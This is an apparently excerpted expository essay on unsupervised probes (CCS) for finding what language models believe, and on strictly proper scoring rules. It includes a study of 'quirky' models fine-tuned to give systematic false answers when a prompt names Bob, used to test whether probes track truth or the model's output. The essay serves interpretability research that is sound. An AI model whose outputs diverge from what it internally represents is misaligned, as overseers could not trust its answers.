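Farquhar and colleagues tested which solutions training does reach, using film reviews that were each followed by a statement that the sentiment was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the examples and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained 50 CCS probes, with different random starting weights, on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

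The probes classified the reviews well until the extra words were added. Accuracy on sentiment then fell to 50%, and many of the probes distinguished Banana examples from Shed examples with 100% accuracy. Two other label-free methods also detected the added words. A probe trained with labels continued to work well, so the activations still encoded sentiment.

Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that gave 1 to every Banana text would have a loss of 2 on those pairs. Laurito and colleagues explain how CCS can still find a probe that depends on the added word. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" raises one number in the activation by 3 in the Banana texts but by only 1 in the Shed texts. Mean subtraction removes the average difference of 2, leaving a difference of +1 in the Banana pairs and −1 in the Shed pairs. A linear probe that picks up this number will output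 "positive" for every Banana pair and "negative" for every Shed pair, with opposite outputs for the two texts in each pair, as the loss requires.

Real datasets don't contain random words like "banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried inserting "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is more worrying for anyone looking for the model's beliefs, since the probe would be reporting someone else's. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the text. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, where they had to state Alice's opinion five times to get a similar result.

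Farquhar and colleagues have even weaker evidence that CCS finds the beliefs of simulated characters. In one experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies, and almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched her answers. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this on three other models. On the Alignment Forum, Farquhar and colleagues describe another attempt, which used statements that implied a political stance. It produced only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most of them still thought their hypothesis was 90% to 95% likely to be right.

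### Whether truth stands out anyway

These experiments show that CCS can find the wrong property, but they don't show that it usually does. Burns and colleagues hold that truth is a salient feature of the activations. If they are right, a method that finds the most prominent difference between the texts in a pair will often find truth, even though other properties can also achieve a low loss.

The best evidence in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" is that CCS probes transfer between tasks. The paper tested probes trained on each dataset on the others, including ones with different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8%, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had only learned which label was more common in its training data couldn't do this. CCS also worked better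 on the middle layers of two models than on their last layers, which suggests that it doesn't just recover what the model is about to output.

Because the probes transfer from one task to another, random words are an unlikely explanation for the 2022 results. Common belief is still a possible explanation, since it would transfer just as truth does.

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It has no consistency loss, but its average accuracy was 70.1%, about a point below that of CCS. They take this as a sign that truth is salient. Farquhar and colleagues, who found that the two methods tend to give the same answers, take it as a sign that CCS finds whatever is salient. Both can be right, in which case CCS finds truth only on datasets where truth is the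 most salient difference within the pairs.

A more direct test needs a model whose outputs are known to differ from what its activations encode. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models, fine-tuning each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In an addition task, for instance, the model accepted sums whose first digit was one too high when the name was Bob. They tested whether a probe would follow Bob's false answers or still pick out the true ones.

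Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, where it rarely matched Bob's answers. It recovered 54% of the gap in AUROC between a probe that predicts Bob's answers and one that predicts Alice's, giving an AUROC of about 0.71. The best labelled method recovered 75%. This supports the defence, because the probe tracked something closer to the truth than to the model's output.

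When trained instead on all the data, as its inventors intended, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.58. Varying the wording of the prompts also hurt performance. On one model, Mistral 7B, the share recovered by probes trained on easy questions fell from 67% to slightly below zero. CCS did well when researchers kept the wording uniform and chose questions they could have labelled themselves, but the purpose of a label-free method was to handle questions that nobody can label.

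### Removing the distractions

Laurito and colleagues use cluster normalisation to remove salient distractions before training the probe. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels much of what distinguishes the two texts, including which one is true, and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages, and the researchers normalise each group separately. In the example above, this would subtract the average difference within each group, 3 for the Banana pairs and 1 for the Shed pairs, so the probe could no longer detect the added word.

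They tested this on Mistral-7B with film reviews.

| | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 85% |

The method recovers over half of the lost accuracy in both cases without using labels. The original problem was also milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, most ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B did no better than chance on sentiment, but only a few had learned to predict her opinion.

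Cluster normalisation doesn't help a probe find truth rather than common belief. It removes properties that the two texts in a pair share. If most people believe a statement, they disbelieve its negation, so common belief differs between the two texts just as truth does. The averaging step that preserves truth therefore also preserves common belief.

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, cluster normalisation, which can't separate what a model knows from what it attributes to a character it is simulating. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65% and 76%. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with either prompt. The activations therefore contained the relevant information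 in both cases, but the direction CCS found depended on whose answers the model was supposed to be giving.

### How much a confident output is worth

*Representation in large language models* (2025) defends probes against a general dismissal. It argues that a successful probe shows that the activations carry information correlated with the property of interest, even if the probe has picked up a substitute for that property. This is a fair reply, but with CCS someone first has to show that the probe is successful, and the LLaMA results make clear that an extreme output can't show this.

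Accuracy on labelled examples is a better guide to how far an output can be trusted. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false before the probe is consulted, and the probe outputs 0.99. Read as a probability, that means odds of 99 to 1. If the probe has the average accuracy of 71.2% from the 2022 experiments, and is equally reliable on true and false statements, the odds of truth are only about 2.5 to 1. For the best of the LLaMA probes in the table, they are 1.3 to 1. If a probe's accuracy is 99%, as on Schouten and Bloem's simplest datasets, its output can be trusted much more, at least for statements of the same kind.

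Even these odds are about whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. A perfect belief probe would be wrong wherever the model was, so low accuracy might reflect false beliefs rather than a bad probe. False beliefs can't explain all of CCS's errors, though, because probes trained with labels recover more of the correct answers from the same activations. High accuracy on settled facts is good evidence that a probe has found something related to truth, and some evidence that it has found what the model believes. The evidence is weakest for disputed statements and popular misconceptions, where truth, common belief and the model's own view are most likely to differ.

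Even if CCS found the right direction, its outputs could suggest a belief where the model has suspended judgement. A model presumably has no view on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe with large weights could still output 0.99 for "even" and 0.01 for "odd".

A probe can fail by detecting the wrong property or by not expressing degrees of belief, and correcting one failure doesn't correct the other. A probe could perfectly separate the statements a model believes from those it doesn't, yet give 0.99 to every statement the model believes. Shrinking the weights of the LLaMA probe until its outputs were 0.6 and 0.4 would still leave it detecting the word "not".

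## What does a strictly proper scoring rule require?

Levinstein and Herrmann's general argument against reading CCS outputs as credences depends on the idea of a strictly proper scoring rule, which comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a formula for scoring probability forecasts. According to *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010), he wanted a reward system that meteorologists would not want to game. If a formula favours bold forecasts, a forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely may announce 100%, and listeners cannot tell that she had doubts.

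### Stated probability, outcome and credence

A scoring rule S(p, x) is a function of a stated probability p for a yes-or-no event and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its value here is a penalty, so lower is better. (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses rewards instead, which only reverses the sign.) The Brier score sets S(p, 1) = (1 − p)² and S(p, 0) = p², so a forecast of 0.7 for rain gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

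A forecaster has to choose p before she knows the outcome. She can only compare reports by the penalty she expects, which weights the two possible penalties by her credence c:

expected penalty = c × S(p, 1) + (1 − c) × S(p, 0).

Here c is what she believes and p is what she says. A rule is proper if, for every credence c, no report has a lower expected penalty than p = c. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty than p = c. The word "strictly" matters because a rule that imposed the same penalty for every report would be proper but would give her no incentive to report her actual credence.

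The definition refers to the forecaster's credence, not to how often the event happens. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, illustrates the difference with two forecasters, Alice and Babur. Both predict a series of similar events, but only Alice's credence matches the true frequency. Suppose that frequency is 0.7 and Babur's credence is 0.9. Under the Brier score, Babur expects a penalty of 0.09 if he reports 0.9 and 0.13 if he reports 0.7, so he has a reason to report his credence honestly even though it is mistaken. In the long run, his penalty will average 0.25, while Alice's will average 0.21.

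The invented model from the first section, which has a credence of 0.9 in statements of which 70% are true, is in the same position as Babur. Reporting 0.7 would lower its actual average penalty, but 0.7 isn't its credence. A strictly proper rule makes the report match the credence only when whoever chooses the report is trying to minimise the penalty they themselves expect.

### Two strictly proper rules

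To prove that the Brier score is strictly proper, write out the expected penalty and rearrange it:

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = c − 2cp + p² = c(1 − c) + (p − c)².

The term c(1 − c) doesn't depend on the report. It is the penalty an honest forecaster expects because she is unsure, and it is largest, at 0.25, when her credence is one half. The term (p − c)² is 0 if she reports her credence and positive otherwise, so only p = c minimizes her expected penalty.

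A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.24 + 0.39² = 0.3921 for reporting 0.99. Reporting 0.99 instead of 0.6 lowers the penalty from 0.16 to 0.0001 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.36 to 0.9801 if the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of that.

The logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

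−c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to p is (p − c)/(p(1 − p)). The denominator is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the slope has the sign of p − c. The expected penalty falls as p rises towards c and increases once p has passed it, which again leaves p = c as the only best report. At a credence of 0.6, honesty has an expected penalty of 0.673 and a report of 0.99 has one of 1.848. A report of exactly 1 has an infinite expected penalty for anyone who is less than certain. Logistic regression, the method behind the labelled probe that Burns and colleagues compared with CCS, minimises this score.

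### Why absolute error fails

Absolute error is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 − p if the event happens and p if it doesn't. It looks as reasonable as the Brier score. It is also what results from an apparently fair scheme that rewards a forecaster with the probability she gave to whatever happened. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, discuss both descriptions, each of which corresponds to a performance measure in machine learning, and point out that the rule is improper. The expected penalty is

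c(1 − p) + (1 − c)p = c + (1 − 2c)p,

which is a straight line in p. If c is above one half, the line slopes down and the best report is 1. If c is below one half, the best report is 0. At exactly one half, every report has the same expected penalty.

These are the expected penalties for someone whose credence is 0.6.

| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
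| 0.01 | 0.588 | 2.767 | 0.598 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.480 |
| 0.99 | 0.392 | 1.848 | 0.402 |
| 1 | 0.400 | infinite | 0.400 |

Under absolute error, raising the report by 0.01 always lowers the penalty by 0.01 if the event happens and raises it by 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks the event more likely than not therefore lowers her expected penalty with each increase, so she reports 1. Under the Brier score, as the report rises, each further increase lowers the penalty by less if the event happens and raises it by more if it doesn't. If her credence is 0.6, these expected changes balance at a report of 0.6.

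Philosophers who use such rules to measure the inaccuracy of credences have a similar reason to avoid absolute error. By that measure, someone with a credence of 0.6 would expect a credence of 1 to be closer to the truth than her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes strictly proper rules as the measures now most commonly assumed in arguments about the accuracy of credences.

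An improper rule doesn't always hide the credence, though. Brehmer and Gneiting work out the best report when the penalty is the error raised to some power a greater than 1. The odds of the best report are the odds of the credence raised to the power 1/(a − 1). A credence of 0.6, which is odds of 1.5, leads to these reports:

| Power of the error | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 |
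| 2 (the Brier score) | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 |

Only squaring the error makes the honest report the best one. With any other power above 1, anyone who knows the power can still work out the forecaster's credence from her report. If she minimises her expected cubed error and reports 0.55, for example, her credence must be about 0.6. The scoring rule can also make this correction itself, which Brehmer and Gneiting call properization. The corrected rule replaces each report with the one that would be best for someone with that credence, then applies the original penalty. For powers above 1, the corrected rule is strictly proper.

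Repairing absolute error gives a weaker rule, one that is proper but not strictly proper. Under absolute error, credences of 0.6 and 0.95 both lead to a report of 1, and no correction can separate them. The repaired rule, called the zero-one rule, imposes a penalty of 0 if the forecast was on the right side of one half and 1 if it was on the wrong side. Its average over many forecasts is the share of wrong answers, so the accuracy figures for CCS are zero-one scores in another form. Scoring by accuracy would give a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 no reason to prefer reporting 0.6 to reporting 0.99.

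### One curve for each rule

Infinitely many rules are strictly proper, and a theorem describes all of them. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general version, published in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes. Savage developed the idea in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and much more general version.

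The theorem is easiest to see on a graph with credence on the horizontal axis and expected penalty on the vertical axis, where each possible report has its own straight line. Under the Brier score, for example, the penalty for reporting 0.6 is 0.36 if the event doesn't happen and 0.16 if it does. Someone with a credence of 0 therefore expects a penalty of 0.36 from this report, someone with a credence of 1 expects 0.16, and everyone else's expected penalty lies on the line between those two points.

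An honest forecaster with credence c expects a penalty of c(1 − c). On the same graph, this is a curve that rises from 0 to 0.25 at c = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at c = 1. The line for the report 0.6 touches the curve at a credence of 0.6 and lies above it everywhere else. For example, a forecaster with a credence of 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 if she reports 0.8 and 0.20 if she reports 0.6.

According to the theorem, every strictly proper penalty has this structure. The honest forecasters' curve is strictly concave, meaning that it bends downwards throughout, and the line for each report is a tangent to it. The construction also works in reverse. Start with any smooth, strictly concave curve G, draw the tangent at p, and read off its height at the two ends of the graph. With G′ for the slope, these heights are

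S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p),

and they are the penalties of a strictly proper rule. If G(p) is p(1 − p), the formulas give (1 − p)² and p², the Brier score. If G is the entropy, the measure of spread from the section on CCS training, they give the logarithmic score. (For rewards, the picture is upside down and the curve is convex.)

The shape of the curve shows whether a rule is strictly proper. The zero-one rule's curve has two straight sides that meet in a peak at one half. A single line lies along each side, so all the credences on that side share the same best reports, and the rule is not strictly proper.

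But a dome alone isn't sufficient. Brehmer and Gneiting note that an honest forecaster with credence c expects a loss of 2c(1 − c) under absolute error, the same as under the version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for both outcomes. Under absolute error, though, the lines aren't tangents to the dome. The line for the report 0.6 falls from 0.6 at credence 0 to 0.4 at credence 1 and cuts through the dome. Someone with a credence of 0.55 expects a loss of 0.495 if she reports it honestly and 0.490 if she reports 0.6, so she does better by exaggerating slightly.

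Gneiting and Raftery also discuss a result by Schervish (1989) that relates scoring rules to practical decisions. Suppose you lose q by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 1 − q by getting wet without one. Carrying the umbrella then gives the smaller expected loss if the probability of rain is above q. A proper rule is equivalent to adding up the losses of many people who use the same forecast but have different thresholds q. It is strictly proper only if every range of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight. If nobody's threshold lay between 0.6 and 0.7, nobody would act differently on a forecast of 0.6 than on one of 0.7. The zero-one rule puts all its weight on a threshold of one half. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic score puts much more weight on those near 0 and 1, where it matters whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

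### Where the CCS loss differs

The CCS loss doesn't take an outcome as an input, so there is no expected penalty to calculate, and in this sense it isn't a scoring rule. Levinstein and Herrmann are right that it isn't strictly proper. Absolute error isn't strictly proper either, but it is still a scoring rule because it compares a credence with an outcome.

When the probe's two outputs sum to 1, the CCS loss equals the Brier penalty the probe would receive if the answer it rates more probable were correct. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, have a CCS loss of 0.16, which is the Brier penalty for giving 0.6 to a true statement. The CCS loss leaves out the penalty of 0.36 for giving 0.6 to a false statement. Under the Brier score, the possible penalty for being wrong keeps a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 from saying 0.99.

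The loss therefore pushes outputs to the extremes and doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. These defects are separate, since a loss can have just one of them. Absolute error also pushes reports to the extremes, but it does depend on the truth, because a report of 1 for a false statement incurs the maximum penalty. The consistency loss is 0 for any two outputs that sum to 1, so it doesn't depend on the truth, but it doesn't push outputs to the extremes either.

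| Penalty | Depends on the truth | Lowest penalty when the credence is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier or logarithmic score | Yes | Output of 0.6 |
| Absolute error | Yes | Output of 1 |
| Consistency loss alone | No | Any output p, if the negation gets 1 − p |
| Full CCS loss | No | Outputs approaching 1 and 0, in either order |

For the penalties that depend on the truth, "lowest" in the last column means lowest in expectation.

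Correcting one defect doesn't correct the other. Suppose a researcher added ground-truth labels and trained the probe with absolute error. If the probe couldn't distinguish the statements in some group, and 60% of them were true, it would minimise its average loss by giving all of them 1. If the researcher instead removed the confidence loss without adding labels, the probe would no longer be pushed towards 0 and 1, but nothing in the training would favour 0.6 over 0.5 or 0.8.

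Levinstein and Herrmann treat the two defects as two routes to the same conclusion, but a rule can use the truth-values that their footnote mentions and still not be strictly proper, as is the case with absolute error. Their verdict that CCS reveals at best categorical beliefs would also fit absolute error better than it fits CCS. Someone who minimises expected absolute error reports 1 when she thinks a statement more likely than not and 0 when she thinks it less likely, so her report shows whether she thinks the statement is more likely true or false. Minimising the CCS loss doesn't guarantee even this, because the loss is the same when the outputs are swapped.

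A researcher without labels could average over the outcome by taking the expected Brier penalty, with the probe's own output p in place of the credence. The result is p(1 − p), the dome again, which is lowest at 0 and 1. With the logarithmic score the result is entropy, so minimising it is entropy minimisation. A forecaster who is nearly certain does expect a low penalty, but she can't lower it by deciding to be more certain, because her credence is fixed and only her report can vary. In the averaged formula, p is both the report and the credence, so training can lower the loss by making the probe more confident about everything.

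### Paying for honest answers

A researcher can use a strictly proper scoring rule to elicit a person's credences. Herrmann and Levinstein describe two standard methods for eliciting credences. In the simpler one, the researcher lets the person choose between receiving a dollar if one statement is true and receiving a dollar if another is true. The choice shows which statement the person considers more likely, but not by how much.

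The other method gets a number by turning the Brier score into a payment. The person announces a credence x in a statement and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.6 who announces 0.6 will receive 84 cents if the statement is true and 64 cents if it is false, and so expects 76 cents. If they announced 0.99 instead, they would receive almost a dollar if it were true but only 2 cents if it were false, and so would expect about 61 cents.

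This method also requires the truth-value, because the researcher has to know how much to pay. But she needs it only after the person has answered. It affects the payment and not the answer, so an overconfident person still announces an overconfident credence.

As described, the method also assumes that the person maximises expected money. Suppose instead that they value money by its square root, so that a dollar is only twice as good as 25 cents. With a credence of 0.6, they would do best by announcing about 0.58, because moving towards one half makes the two possible payments more equal. Fang and colleagues give the standard correction, which is to choose payments whose value to the person, rather than their dollar amount, follows the scoring rule. In this example, the researcher would pay the square of each original dollar amount, so an announcement of 0.6 would earn about 71 cents or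 41 cents. This correction requires her to know how the person values money.

A researcher can tell a language model in a prompt that it will receive money according to its Brier score, and the model will output a number. But the model can't receive the money, and Herrmann and Levinstein add that it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it could. Strict propriety concerns which report is best for someone who wants to minimise an expected penalty or maximise an expected payment. If the model has neither aim, strict propriety implies nothing about the number it outputs.

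Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the penalty used to train a probe applies to the probe and not to the language model. Training changes the probe's weights to reduce the penalty, but the model's activations are the same whatever the probe outputs.

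## Does training a probe to match credences need ground-truth labels?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue in the footnote for a conclusion that would apply to every label-free probe, even one trained with a better loss than CCS's. Their argument can be written in steps as follows.

1. To make a probe's outputs match a model's credences, a researcher has to train the probe with a strictly proper scoring rule.
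2. A strictly proper scoring rule takes the truth-values of the statements as an input.
3. Therefore the researcher needs ground-truth labels.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave the first step unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

A label-free loss depends only on the language model's activations and the probe's weights. Suppose a model finished its training before a football final, and a researcher gives it the sentence "The home team won the final". The model computes the same activations whoever won, so the result of the match can't affect which probe the training selects. Likewise, if any number of truth-values in a dataset changed but the activations didn't, each probe's loss would stay the same. So no label-free method is guaranteed to find the truth unless some further assumption rules out most of those changes.

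But the model's credence that the home team won is also the same whoever won. A probe that reports credences should therefore give the same output in both cases, although that would be a fault in a probe for truth. A probe trained with labels might give different outputs, because the label for the sentence would be 1 if the team won and 0 if it lost. Many useless probes also meet this requirement, so meeting it doesn't show that a probe reports credences.

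This makes the first step doubtful. A credence is a fact about the model, so other facts about the model might be enough to train a probe to match it. For instance, a researcher could score the probe's outputs against the model's own answers, or require the outputs to obey the laws of probability. Neither approach uses ground-truth labels.

Training needs only the average Brier penalty over all the statements, and there are ways to estimate that average without knowing whether any individual statement is true. This weakens the step about truth-values, which looks safer because calculating the penalty for a single statement does require knowing whether it is true.

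### What the labels contribute

When a linear probe is trained with the logarithmic score, the penalty for a statement with logit z is ln(1 + e^z) if the statement is false and ln(1 + e^z) − z if it is true. The researcher can calculate ln(1 + e^z) without labels and needs them only to determine which statements have their z subtracted.

Since z is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus an offset, the total to subtract depends only on the share of statements that are true and the average activation of the true ones. Someone who knew both could train the same probe as someone with a full set of labels, without knowing whether any particular statement was true. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) use this property of logistic regression to train classifiers on unlabelled data. They get the missing averages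 from how different parts of the input agree.

### Accuracy from agreement

Accuracy is the simplest example. Suppose three classifiers judge whether statements are true, and they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Each is as accurate on true statements as on false ones, and their errors are independent, so one classifier's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. A researcher who has only their verdicts can count how often each pair agrees. The best two are both right on 72% of statements (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong on 2% (0.1 × 0.2), so they agree on 74%.

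| Classifiers | Agree | Disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| 90% and 70% | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| 80% and 70% | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

Call the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones a classifier's margin. The margins here are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and each difference in the table is the product of two of them. If the researcher multiplies the first two differences and divides by the third, the margins of the two weaker classifiers cancel:

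(0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64.

This is the square of the best classifier's margin, so the researcher can work out without labels that the margin is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%.

She had to assume that the classifiers were better than chance. Since −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, classifiers that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same table. She also had to assume that their errors were independent, because the multiplication works only if they are. And she needed the third classifier, because a single difference of 0.48 could come from margins of 0.8 and 0.6, or from margins of 0.96 and 0.5, which would mean accuracies of 98% and 75%.

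*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) extends the method to any number of classifiers. It ranks them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on the two classes, using only the covariances between their predictions. It leaves the same ambiguity of sign. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, also use statistics on three classifiers at a time and prove that their estimates approach the correct values as the amount of data grows, again assuming independence.

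### Training on an estimated loss

Accuracy wouldn't be enough to train a probe for credences, because it isn't a strictly proper scoring rule. Steinhardt and Liang apply the same reasoning to losses that depend on the stated probability, including the logarithmic score. They assume that the input divides into three parts, or views, that are independent given the correct answer. The loss must also be built from separate contributions by the three views, as in logistic regression, where each view adds its own term to the logit.

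The method uses unlabelled data to compute the average contribution of each view, the average product of contributions for each pair of views, and the average product for all three. These averages give a set of equations whose unknowns are how common each answer is and how strongly, on average, each view favours each answer when a given answer is correct. Solving the equations gives the average loss. The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate and the new data don't resemble its training data.

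The method needs an enormous amount of data if the views contain almost no information about the answer, and it fails if they contain none. It also can't tell which class is which. In Steinhardt and Liang's example, someone uses a classifier for the digits 0 and 1 after the meanings of "0" and "1" have been swapped, and nothing in the unlabelled images reveals the swap. To train a new classifier, they therefore start from a seed model, an existing classifier that matches the correct labels better than it matches any reshuffling of them.

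They tested the method on handwritten digits, which they altered to make the assumption true. To make an image of a 4, for example, they picked three images of 4s at random and took every third pixel from each. They then darkened parts of the test images and estimated the loss of a classifier trained on undarkened ones. The estimates were accurate. Training on the unlabelled test images also worked, but only when the darkening was fairly strong; with little darkening, the new classifier did worse than the seed model. In one version they trained the seed model on 300 labelled images, which usually worked but gave more variable results.

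This is a counterexample to the second step of the argument, if that step means that every statement in the training data needs a label. Steinhardt and Liang minimised an estimate of a strictly proper loss on unlabelled images. They trained the seed model on labelled images, but from a different version of the data.

Their result is consistent with the football final example, because their method would also select the same classifier if the correct answers changed and the inputs stayed the same. But the independence assumption rules out nearly all such changes. If someone reversed the truth-values of a random fifth of the statements, all three views would tend to be wrong on that same fifth, so their errors would no longer be independent.

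### Scoring against an unreliable label

Economists have studied the similar problem of paying human forecasters for honest probabilities on questions whose answers will come too late or never. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, begin with an easier case, in which the researcher has an unreliable label for each question and knows how unreliable it is.

Let e₁ be the chance that a true statement gets the label "false", and e₀ the chance that a false statement gets the label "true". Scoring a forecaster against these unreliable labels as if they were the truth would distort her reports. With e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1, a forecaster with a credence of 0.9 expects the label "true" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, so under the Brier score she would do best to report 0.73 instead of 0.9.

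Liu and colleagues remove the distortion by changing the penalties. If S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the ordinary penalties for reporting p on a true and a false statement, the corrected ones are

label "true": [(1 − e₀) S(p, 1) − e₁ S(p, 0)]/(1 − e₁ − e₀),

label "false": [(1 − e₁) S(p, 0) − e₀ S(p, 1)]/(1 − e₁ − e₀).

These are the penalties for a report of 0.6 under the Brier score, with the same error rates.

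| | Label "true" | Label "false" | Average if the statement is true | Average if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.200 | 0.340 |
| Corrected | 0.103 | 0.389 | 0.160 | 0.360 |

The averages in the bottom row equal the penalties the forecaster would get from a perfect label. This holds for every report, so the corrected rule is strictly proper whenever the original is. The correction comes from machine learning, where researchers use it to train classifiers on data with some wrong labels, so it could be used to train a probe too.

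The correction requires that, among statements with the same truth value, the label's errors are unrelated to the forecaster's information. It also requires that 1 − e₁ − e₀ isn't 0, because then the label would carry no information about the truth. As the label gets worse, the corrected penalties vary more. If both error rates were 0.45, a report of 0.6 would get a penalty of −0.74 for one label and 1.26 for the other. The average penalty would still be correct, but a researcher would need a very large number of statements to estimate it accurately.

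The harder question is how anyone could know the error rates. The usual way is to check a sample of the labels against the truth, which takes some ground-truth labels, though far fewer than one for each statement. Liu and colleagues avoid even this by using other forecasters as the source of the labels. For each question, they pick another forecaster at random and turn her probability into a verdict by a weighted coin toss, so a forecast of 0.8 becomes "true" 80% of the time. They then record how often one such verdict is "true", how often two verdicts on the same question are both "true", and how often three are. If a share t of the statements is true, these rates are

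t(1 − e₁) + (1 − t)e₀,

t(1 − e₁)² + (1 − t)e₀²,

t(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − t)e₀³.

That gives three equations for three unknowns, but they have two solutions. Rates of 52%, 38.8% and 30.8% fit if 60% of the statements are true and the forecasters make few mistakes (e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1). They fit equally well if 40% of the statements are true and the forecasters are usually wrong. To choose between the two, the researcher has to know whether more than half of the statements are true, which Liu and colleagues describe as one bit of information.

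For contrast pairs that bit doesn't exist, because exactly one text in each pair is true and so exactly half the statements are true. The researcher could use only one text from each pair, or add some questions with known answers, as *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) suggests for such cases. She could also assume that the verdicts are better than chance, as in the example with three classifiers. Each of these options adds a little information about the truth.

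Liu and colleagues' other assumptions are stronger. The questions must be similar enough for a forecaster to be equally reliable on all of them, and each forecaster must follow the same policy throughout, honest or not. Most importantly, the forecasters' information must be independent given the truth. If they share what Liu and colleagues call "side information", which they could use to coordinate their reports, no scheme can elicit honest forecasts without access to the truth.

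The assumptions seem to hold well enough for the technique to be useful with human forecasters. On 14 sets of real forecasts, the corrected scores reflected the forecasters' true accuracy better than scores from other schemes that don't use outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a test of the technique on questions that would never resolve.

### Proxies and peers

A researcher could also look for an unbiased proxy instead of correcting a biased label. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule that penalises the squared distance between a forecast and a proxy, where the proxy is a probability rather than an outcome. If an event has a probability of 0.7 and the proxy is 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, the best forecast is 0.7, even though the proxy never has that value. The rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy on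 average equals the event's probability.

Witkowski and colleagues used the average of everyone's forecasts as their proxy, after moving it closer to 0 or 1, whichever was nearer. If the average is m, the proxy is m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), which turns 0.7 into 0.84. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament with 426 forecasters and 98 questions, scoring forecasters against this proxy predicted their accuracy on other questions almost as well as Brier scores based on the actual outcomes did. Witkowski and colleagues accept that such a proxy will be slightly biased in practice.

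Raising the exponent in that formula from 1 to 2 doubles the logit of the average forecast, just as doubling the weights of a probe doubles its logits. Choosing the exponent is therefore the same problem as choosing how steep a probe's outputs should be. Witkowski and colleagues used 2 because it had worked best in earlier seasons of the tournament, so the value came from questions with known outcomes.

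*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes both approaches as estimating the score that a strictly proper rule would give if the truth were available. Older schemes for paying people without checking their answers, known as peer prediction, are less ambitious. They pay each person according to how her report compares with someone else's on the same question. She earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest, but she may earn more by answering "yes" if everyone else always does. Liu and Chen cite experiments in which people settled into dishonest patterns more often than the honest one, though Witkowski and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed.

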